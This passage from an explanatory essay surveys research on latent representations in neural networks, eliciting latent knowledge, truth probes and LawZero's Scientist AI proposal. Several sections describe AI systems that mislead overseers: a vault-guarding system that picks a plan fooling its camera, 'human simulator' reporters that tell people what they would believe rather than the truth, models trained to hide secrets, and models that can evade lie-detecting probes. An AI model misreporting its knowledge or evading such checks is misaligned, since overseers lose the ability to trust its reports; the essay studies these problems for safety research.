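If *f*(*x*) has *M* entries, then *M* sufficiently different outputs give *M* linear equations, which determine *f*(*x*) from the log-odds on the left. If two models have the same log-odds, their equations differ only in the coefficients, so each model's *f*(*x*) is a linear transformation of the other's. The early language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs, far more than the number of entries in its representation, so it has more than enough equations.

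This theorem supports the claim of uniqueness only for the last layer of the network. A linear transformation can mix variables, as in the microphone example, so the theorem does not show that any single entry in the list is meaningful. Because the network calculates *f*(*x*) from the input, the representation cannot contain information that the input lacks. Two networks can both forecast a 30% death rate for patients with indistinguishable tumours, but neither can identify which patients have the aggressive type.

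Real networks never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the result can fail even when the disagreement is small. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear transformation relates their representations. Suppose a photograph shows a car. One model gives "truck" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "frog" 1 in 100 million, and another model swaps these probabilities. The divergence between them is only about 0.0009, because both labels are so improbable. But their log-odds for truck against frog differ by about 18, and the log-odds determine the representation.

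Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle by swapping labels and then lengthening the output vectors *g*(*y*), which makes both models more confident in the right label. The similarity score in the table would be 1 if a pair's representations were linear transformations of each other.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
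| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each training input has only one correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have dissimilar representations.

Something similar happened when they trained a classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their similarity score was 0.55. These networks are evidence that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations. They don't illustrate the more surprising theorem about nearly identical predictions, because they disagreed about many individual photographs, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

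Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter measure of distance between models, for which a small distance does guarantee similar representations. It compares log-probabilities, so disagreements about very improbable outputs count as much as others. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations with M entries, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε. For 1,000 entries, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, whose representations had only two entries, were too far apart for it to apply. Ordinary training does not minimise this distance. In tests on artificial data, however, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, which is some evidence that larger models agree.

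### Hidden variables that any good model must contain

Some latent variables are easier to recover than others. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but use different latent variables. In each model, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the latent variable. Suppose also that the first model's latent variable, Λ, can be determined from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. A latent variable with both properties is called a *natural latent*. The value of Λ can then be worked out from the value of the second model's latent variable.

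The proof uses the fact that Λ can be calculated from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, with the same result. Given the second model's latent variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two calculations are independent too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. The value of the second model's latent variable therefore determines the value of Λ.

The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because it can be estimated from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are nearly independent once it is known. If the first model is the true process, the theorem gives the kind of guarantee that the argument from scale needs. Any model that predicts the gas perfectly, and whose latent variable explains why parts of the gas are related, must contain the temperature in some form. Approximate versions of the theorem allow small departures from both conditions.

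No weaker conditions give the same guarantee. A rival model can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent variable, since conditioning on either makes the two independent. Λ is therefore a function of every rival's latent variable only if each observable determines Λ. The tumour type in the earlier example does not meet this condition, because neither a patient's death nor anything else on record reveals it. This makes the theorem more useful for hidden quantities that many observables clearly reveal than for those that are hardest to measure.

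### Whether networks are converging

Huh and colleagues tested whether networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text converge. They used captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

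They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world, for networks that learn to recognise which observations occur close together in time. The similarity between the representations of *a* and *b* then settles, apart from a constant, on

$$\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Images and text give the same values because the proof assumes a one-to-one match between events in the world and observations of either kind. Under that assumption nothing is hidden, since every observation reveals exactly which event occurred. Huh and colleagues say that the proof does not strictly hold when observations lose information, as nearly all real ones do. Even in the idealised world, the network learns only which events occur together, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that this almost never determines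 what causes what.

Several studies in 2026 re-examined the evidence from real networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that longer representations can look more similar by chance. Deeper networks can too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs of images and captions. For *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities among items, the correction reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

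Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 images, so an image's ten nearest neighbours might resemble it only loosely. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Longer captions brought vision and language models closer, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

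They also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. In the earlier trend, more capable language models agreed more closely with vision. The recent models did not continue this trend when capability was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model predicts ordinary text.

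In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they use criteria of different strength. An image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it when chosen from 15 million candidates than from 1,024, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from the stricter criterion. They also found that correcting the best match among all layers can remove a real trend in CKA. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They concluded that whether the overall pattern of distances converges remains an open question.

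*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a middle position, distinguishing agreement about relations between items from agreement about distances. Part of its evidence comes from the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the earlier evidence about nearest neighbours.

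Agreement between networks would not show that they are right. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without a stronger test of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. Networks trained on overlapping internet data can also share omissions, just as several medical tests can miss the same early cases.

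### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

A more direct test is to train a network on data from a process that researchers already understand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions in held-out solar systems.

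They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions led to the correct law every time.

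Missing information may explain part of this failure. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so positions alone give little information about the size of the force. Missing information cannot explain all of the failure, because the positions do give the distance to the sun, and three of the five formulas do not include distance.

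Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks' preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a network trained on New York taxi routes could give valid directions while implying a street map unlike the real one.

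Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed. The network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were adjacent. After training on 20 billion of these values, it still had only a rough map of space. In smaller experiments, they found that more data improved the map with diminishing returns and longer representations soon stopped helping, but using fewer bins helped much more.

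Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that it learned to tolerate small errors. When this network was given a long stretch of an orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as Kepler had described orbits before Newton. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the force. Their planets all orbited suns of the same strength, which made the task easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set.

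Both approaches can predict an undisturbed orbit. But if a rocket pushed the planet onto a new path, the ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, while the law of force would still apply. The restriction to recent positions helped because, under gravity, two positions a short time apart are enough to work out the next one. For a process that also depends on its more distant past, the same restriction would be a false assumption. A larger network given a longer history can represent both kinds of process, but it can fit a record of undisturbed orbits without learning the law of force.

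These networks are small by current standards, so the experiments do not show what the largest models of 2026 have learned. A commercial language model can reproduce Newton's law, but it was trained on textbooks that report the results of centuries of experiments. Those textbooks are a different kind of data from a longer list of planetary positions.

### More of the same data, or a new kind

Larger datasets often also contain new kinds of data, so people can easily think size caused an improvement that came from the new kinds of data. In the microphone example, a million more hours of recording with both people in the room would not separate the two models, but a few seconds recorded after one of them left would. The morning change in loudness helped in a similar way, although nobody had arranged it as an experiment.

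Most tests of convergence have used images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in networks that predict how an action will change the state of the world.

Some theorems connect acting well with knowing causes. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of interventions on that environment. A later paper by Richens and colleagues makes a related argument about agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals.

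Suppose a computer system has to choose between the drug that turns aggressive tumours into mild ones and another treatment whose death rate is known. If the drug's true death rate is 10%, a system that always chooses correctly will choose the drug when the other treatment's rate is above 10% and the other treatment when it is below. An observer could therefore learn the drug's effect by varying the other treatment's death rate and noting when the system's choice changes.

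But the theorems assume that the agent already makes good decisions, and do not show how it could learn to make them from passive records. The two tumour models put the drug's death rate at 10% and 20%. If the other treatment's death rate is 15%, the right choice depends on which model is true, and records of past deaths cannot show which one is.

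## Asking a trained predictor what is true

A network that predicts well may contain information that its predictions don't show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a trained system to report what it represents as true, including facts that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to train a network to answer questions about this information.

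Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Its predictor takes recent camera images and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them.

Suppose the best ordinary plan gives a 95% chance that the camera will still show the diamond tomorrow. Another plan, which lets a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and take the real one, gives a 99% chance. The system will choose the second plan. But the predictor could forecast that video correctly only if its calculations somehow reflected the photograph. If people could find out from the predictor whether the diamond would still be there, they could reject the plan.

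### Two reporters that fit the same answers

Engineers could add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge confidently, and hope it also answers correctly on harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own variables for the diamond's position into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

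| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a photograph | No | No | Yes |

If all the training scenes are like the first two, the reporters are observationally equivalent. They differ only in scenes where people are fooled. Plans picked at random may rarely lead to such scenes, but the system picks plans for how good they look, which makes such scenes much more likely.

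Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training scenes in a predictable way, the human simulator fits the labels perfectly by reproducing those mistakes, while the direct translator's correct answers for those scenes are marked wrong. Training then favours the human simulator, just as the death records favoured the worse of two tumour models in an earlier example.

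Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved general versions of both results. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model of the world. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the method has no bias toward any of the systems that perform equally well. The second theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often. Real training methods do have biases, such as one toward simple solutions, but nobody has shown that these make honesty more likely. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that only make predictions, such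 as the proposed Scientist AI. The next section covers its designers' answer to the problem.

### When there is nothing correct to report

A human simulator gives a false answer although the predictor represents the theft. Another failure occurs when the predictor has no variable that matches the question. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy that will always look the same on camera. Distinguishing the two stones would not improve the predicted video, so training does not reward it, and the predictor might not represent the swap for even a perfect translator to report.

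A scale under the diamond would help, because the predictor would then need to represent the diamond's weight. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the sensors.

They were more concerned with an intermediate case, *ontology mismatch*, in which the predictor's variables are very different from human concepts. It might track atoms and have no variable for "diamond", or forecast events in a society from principles that don't involve individual people. A correct translation may exist, but it could be extremely complicated. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, so their theorems cover only misreporting.

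### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed remedy by looking for any plausible case in which it would fail. They reject the remedy if they find one, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people.

One remedy is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits one and the observer checks only three others, the observer will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer will then give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator will be right.

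Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a tireless observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match every label, because a person devised every attack. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person understands.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the scene, while a translator only has to locate the answer. However, the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the rule that turns their positions into "the diamond is in the room" could be longer than a description of human reasoning. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because a translator can reuse the predictor's calculations.

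### Searching for truth by its consistency

Researchers can test such ideas on language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched the models' internal representations, or *activations*, for a direction that behaves like truth, without using labels.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A *probe*, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, gives each text a probability of being true. Call these *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), chooses the probe with the lowest average value of

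$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, and one that gives 1 and 0 scores zero. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the score unchanged, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions.

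On ten sets of questions with published answers, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to induce false answers, lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models kept answering correctly, so the evidence that CCS can find the truth when a model gives false answers comes mainly from one model.

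Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the criterion does not single out truth, because any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy it perfectly. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. Setting *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the formula zero, which is the best possible score.

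The proof doesn't show that CCS will learn such a feature, and a simple probe may be unable to express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film-review prompt given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

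When Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice instead, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This resembles the human simulator, but they noted that the probe might simply be detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would give, though other unsupervised methods usually identified the topic correctly.

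Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to have the same problem. A language model can better predict what people write if it represents what different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Recent tests with known answers

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of these methods. The researchers used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods could learn only from unlabelled examples or from labelled examples of an easier task, and the researchers scored them against correct labels they had held back.

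In one test, each mathematics problem had a right and a wrong solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate, almost every method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The exception, a combination of many probes, did not solve the other problems reliably.

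Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed true answer, so a good method should give them middling scores. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUC above 0.8, but all of them gave roughly as confident scores to the political judgements as to the mathematics. A high score from a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has an answer.

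Training on easy questions sometimes worked. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is greater distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87 in the larger model, but only 0.67 in the smaller one. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no other method exceeded 0.75.

Other studies found that probes transfer unevenly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes with correct labels on three language models and found that they transferred between some pairs of tasks but generally failed on new ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from the fourth layer onward that were trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts. But on negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, which means they almost always rated false statements above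 true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe.

### Answers that a model withholds

Researchers can also create the gap between what a model represents and what it reports. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models that were trained to keep a secret, so the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Several techniques, including some that examined the models' internal calculations, helped auditors uncover the secrets.

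Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it isn't given a reason to answer wrongly. The method finds the direction in which activations at the correct option differ from those at the wrong ones, then applies that direction to new questions. When prompts told eight models to answer wrongly, the method picked out the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models could not answer. After *unlearning*, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, its accuracy fell to about the same level as on those questions. This is good evidence that a probe can sometimes distinguish an answer the model is withholding from one it lacks. Dingeto warns that a model trained to evade the method can defeat it.

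It is harder to tell from a model's answers alone whether it is withholding facts or never learned them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) scored censored models partly on how many relevant facts they mentioned. Asking Qwen3-32B to continue a text raised its honesty score from 42.8% to 62.9%, while an uncensored model from another developer scored 94.0%. Qwen may still have scored lower for either reason.

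Internal signs that something is wrong can be ambiguous too. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were writing them. In all 19 models, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, but almost none reported tampering. Some attributed the change to a typo or a joke. An odd word would raise surprise whatever its cause, so the models may have had no variable representing tampering that they could report.

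Most of these tests are limited because people know the answers. On an ordinary exam question, the truth and what a well-informed person would say are the same, so Dingeto's probe could be tracking either. To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, an experimenter needs questions that people get wrong but whose correct answers are on record.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test of this kind. Five annotators tried to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right only 60% of the time on the test set, while the blog records gave the correct answer. The study's unsupervised method looks for labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. It got more accurate answers from the language model than prompting with the annotators' labels did. But the method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly defined a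 good poem as one that mentions the sun. It can find a distinction that is already prominent in the model, as the bloggers' gender evidently was. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no records show the correct answer, for example when looking for crimes by AI systems that people would not notice, a method could fail without anyone finding out until the damage was done.

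## Predictors trained toward a Bayesian posterior over statements

Most attempts to find out what an AI system represents as true use a system trained for something else. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training one to estimate the truth from the start. Their *Scientist AI* would contain a *Predictor*, a neural network that answers each question by estimating the probability a Bayesian would assign after seeing all the training data. They hope people could rely on its answers about facts nobody can check and use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

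The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the work as still under way, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for the data and training rather than a finished method.

### From "someone wrote X" to "X is true"

If the internet filled up with pages claiming the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. The Scientist AI's data would instead go through *contextualization*, which turns each sentence into a record of who wrote it and when. "The Earth is flat" becomes "source S asserted that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the assertion is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs enter the data as facts.

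The truth of each assertion then becomes a latent variable. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might explain a record. For every record of someone asserting X, the Explainer must propose "X is true", and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. The source may have written X because it is true, because they were mistaken, or because they wanted to mislead. To learn what the system represents as true, a user asks about X itself rather than about what a person would say.

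Contextualization is meant to address the human simulator, a reporter that repeats what people would conclude. It records a person's mistaken judgement in the data as a judgement, not a fact, so training does not penalise the Predictor for contradicting it. But if people make no mistakes about the facts they verify, "X is true" and "people would conclude X" fit those facts equally well. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the network may contain information it cannot express in words.

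The design also tries to prevent the Predictor from acquiring goals. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), today's systems learn to imitate people and then to win users' approval, and either can lead to goals that nobody intended. The Predictor's training would therefore never reward an answer for its effects on the world. A separate *guardrail* would withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

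A forecast can still influence what it forecasts. In the earlier example of patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. If doctors give radiotherapy only when the forecast is above 30%, forecasts of 40% and 20% will both come true. The Predictor would estimate survival under each forecast it might issue, written do(forecast = *q*). The code around it would then choose between the forecasts that come true using an explicit rule, such as preferring less harm. This would rule out the 20% forecast as long as the Predictor's causal estimates are correct.

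### A correct model, and data that can find it

The argument that the Predictor would be accurate rests on these premises, numbered as in the paper:

| Premise | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Requirement 3.11 | The model class contains a correct model |
| Requirement 3.16 | With enough data, the records reveal as much about causes as observable facts can |
| Assumption 4.10 | The best explanations of what people write usually involve facts about the world |
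| Remark 4.7 and Assumption 4.11 | Statements about latent variables keep their intended meaning |
| Assumption 4.13 | The Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all questions |

To satisfy Requirement 3.11, Bengio and colleagues use a very large model class, in which each hypothesis is a causal model written as a computer program of any length. They argue that such programs can express every known scientific model. This is a strong answer to statistical misspecification, because the class of all programs includes the curves that a class of straight lines leaves out.

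But the larger class also contains many false models that fit the data perfectly, including both of the earlier tumour models. The Predictor's posterior ranks such models by a prior that favours short programs. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2^−*L* for a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to describe. If one tumour model takes ten bits more than the other, the prior favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. Death records will never change those odds, even if the shorter model is false.

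Bengio recognises that several causal models can fit even unlimited observational data, and gives this as a reason to use a posterior. Ordinary training tends to settle on one model, while a posterior can keep them all. If the prior gives the two tumour models equal probability, the Predictor will assign equal probability to death rates of 10% and 20% under the drug, and a cautious doctor can plan for 20%. This advantage disappears if the prior favours one model by 1,000 to 1.

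Requirement 3.16 is that the dataset, as it grows, must reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts together could. Observable facts include anything someone might observe directly or deduce from observations, but the paper counts people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. The data can therefore meet the requirement without showing whether the student in the earlier example likes video games or gives in to temptation. A guardrail would often face questions of this kind, such as whether someone buying a chemical intends to make a poison.

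A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that no amount of data can reveal causes without experiments or causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects, which is built into the models in the Scientist AI paper. The Scientist AI would also learn from experiments people have already run. The objection is therefore correct in principle but matters most for questions nobody has tested by experiment.

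The paper also requires future events to follow the same causal laws as past ones. This requirement is reasonable for physics but harder to apply to societies. In Lucas's model, for example, the Predictor would have to learn how sellers interpret prices, not just the past relation between inflation and output.

### Ten reports about a food additive

According to Assumption 4.10, the models that come to dominate the posterior will usually use facts about the world to explain what people write. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that one fact can explain many records. For example, a compound's toxicity would explain chemists' warnings, hospital reports and a product recall. A model without this fact would need a separate explanation for each.

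This argument is strongest when the records have separate origins. Suppose ten sources have reported on a new food additive, and each source is right 70% of the time. Eight say that the additive is safe and two say that it is harmful. Before reading the reports, a Bayesian considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the sources err independently, each report multiplies the odds in favour of its own answer by 0.7/0.3, so the odds that the additive is safe are

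$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{8-2}\approx 161,$$

which is a probability of 99.4%. But if the eight copied a single source, their reports count as one. The odds are then (0.7/0.3)^(1−2), or 3 to 7, and the probability that the additive is safe is only 30%.

A Bayesian can consider both explanations. Suppose the eight sources have the same owner, and the prior gives a 10% probability that they copied one report. The ten answers are about 40 times as likely if the eight copied, so the probability of copying rises to 82%. The probability that the additive is safe is then 43%.

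This example supports the designers' case for an unrestricted model class. Suppose a guardrail blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm. It would block the additive if its model gave copying a prior of even 1 in 7,000, but would let it through if the model ruled out copying.

This works only if the Predictor's hypotheses include copying. When the network assigns a very low probability to a plausible hypothesis, Bengio calls that hypothesis a *missing mode*, and he considers this the most serious kind of error. Drawing more hypotheses from the same network probably won't reveal it, because the network almost never generates it. Bengio suggests searching more widely, including among published theories. General knowledge that news sites copy each other would help, but the Predictor would still have to apply it to these eight.

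A dataset can also be misleading for reasons other than copying. Bengio assumes the data are not "consistently erroneous", because otherwise the posterior could support completely wrong conclusions.

### Whether "true" keeps its meaning

Copying can often be detected because sources that copy each other also agree on other subjects. It can be harder to distinguish the truth from a mistaken belief that many sources share. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often observers, such as doctors, make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. As with the latent class models for medical tests, the method's latent variable may represent something other than the right answer that the observers have in common.

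Suppose the data include many yes-or-no claims, half of them true, and ten sources report on each. On any claim, each source independently agrees with some latent variable 90% of the time. If that variable is the truth, an eight-to-two split gives odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favour of the majority. If it is instead a common belief that is right 75% of the time, the same split makes the majority's answer only about 75% likely to be true. Both models give the reports the same distribution, so more reports cannot show which model is correct.

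A preference for short programs doesn't solve this problem. If all the reports in a program depend on one latent variable, calling that variable "true" or "widely believed" doesn't change the program. Adding a separate variable for the truth would make the program longer, so the prior may give more weight to a program that treats the common belief as the truth.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the words that name the latent variable also appear in many other contexts. The statement "the additive is harmful" has to fit with its translations, statements it implies or contradicts, information about each source, and laboratory measurements. If the Predictor used it to mean "most people think the additive is harmful", that meaning would conflict with some of this evidence, and the model would need a longer description to explain the exceptions. The argument is convincing for the shape of the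 Earth, because satellites and aircraft provide an enormous number of measurements that conflict with the belief that it is flat.

The reply is weaker when measurements are rare. Translations and logical implications do little to separate truth from belief, since a person's mistaken beliefs can also be translated and be consistent with each other. Measurements are more informative. If researchers checked 1,000 of the claims and found the common belief right on 750, the model that treated the belief as the truth would fit badly. The Predictor could apply the 75% figure to unchecked claims if the belief was about as reliable there, but that further assumption is especially hard to check for claims about people's intentions.

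Under Assumption 4.11, a Predictor with enough data and computing power will not confidently rule out the meaning a user intended. Uncertainty about meaning should then make its answers less extreme. If the Predictor assigned equal probability to both interpretations of the latent variable, it would give the majority's answer a probability of about 87.5% instead of nearly 100%. A guardrail with a 1% limit on the chance of error would then withhold the answer.

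The evidence for this assumption is that current language models understand language well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this skill does not guarantee that a latent variable has its intended meaning. They call for tests, such as checking that the system answers differently about "X is true" and "someone asserted X" when it should, and that its answers stay the same after translation.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this a difficult part of the research. He had arguments that the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but could not completely rule out drift. He suggested comparing these meanings with those used by a normal language model. That would catch strange meanings, but a normal language model also learns from what people write, so it is a poor check on whether "true" has come to mean "widely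 believed".

### Converging on the posterior

Even if the posterior is accurate, the Predictor still has to learn it. Under Assumption 4.13, the share of users' questions on which the Predictor is far from the posterior approaches zero as training continues. The posterior usually can't be calculated exactly, so this is an assumption about how well an approximation will work. It also allows exceptions. A Predictor that answers a million questions a day and is close to the posterior on 99.9% of them could still be far off on the other 1,000, and anyone trying to get past a guardrail would look for those.

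Bengio and colleagues use Assumption 4.13 to prove in Proposition 4.14 that the Predictor will have *epistemic caution*. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.1, an answer of 96% is a failure when the posterior is 85%. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor's probability and the posterior. The assumption makes such gaps rare, so failures are rare.

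Caution in this sense means agreement with the posterior, not with the truth. If the prior rules out copying, the posterior probability that the additive is safe is 99.4%. A Predictor that outputs 99.4% is then fully cautious, even if the additive is poisonous.

Proposition 4.16 gives a stronger guarantee for observable statements whose truth can be deduced from the data, such as a theorem that follows from known axioms. With enough data and computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct classification of these statements as true or false. But the paper notes that most statements are not of this kind. For future harms, it proposes asking about the posterior itself, for example whether the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95. The prior and the data determine the answer exactly, even though nobody knows whether the harm will happen.

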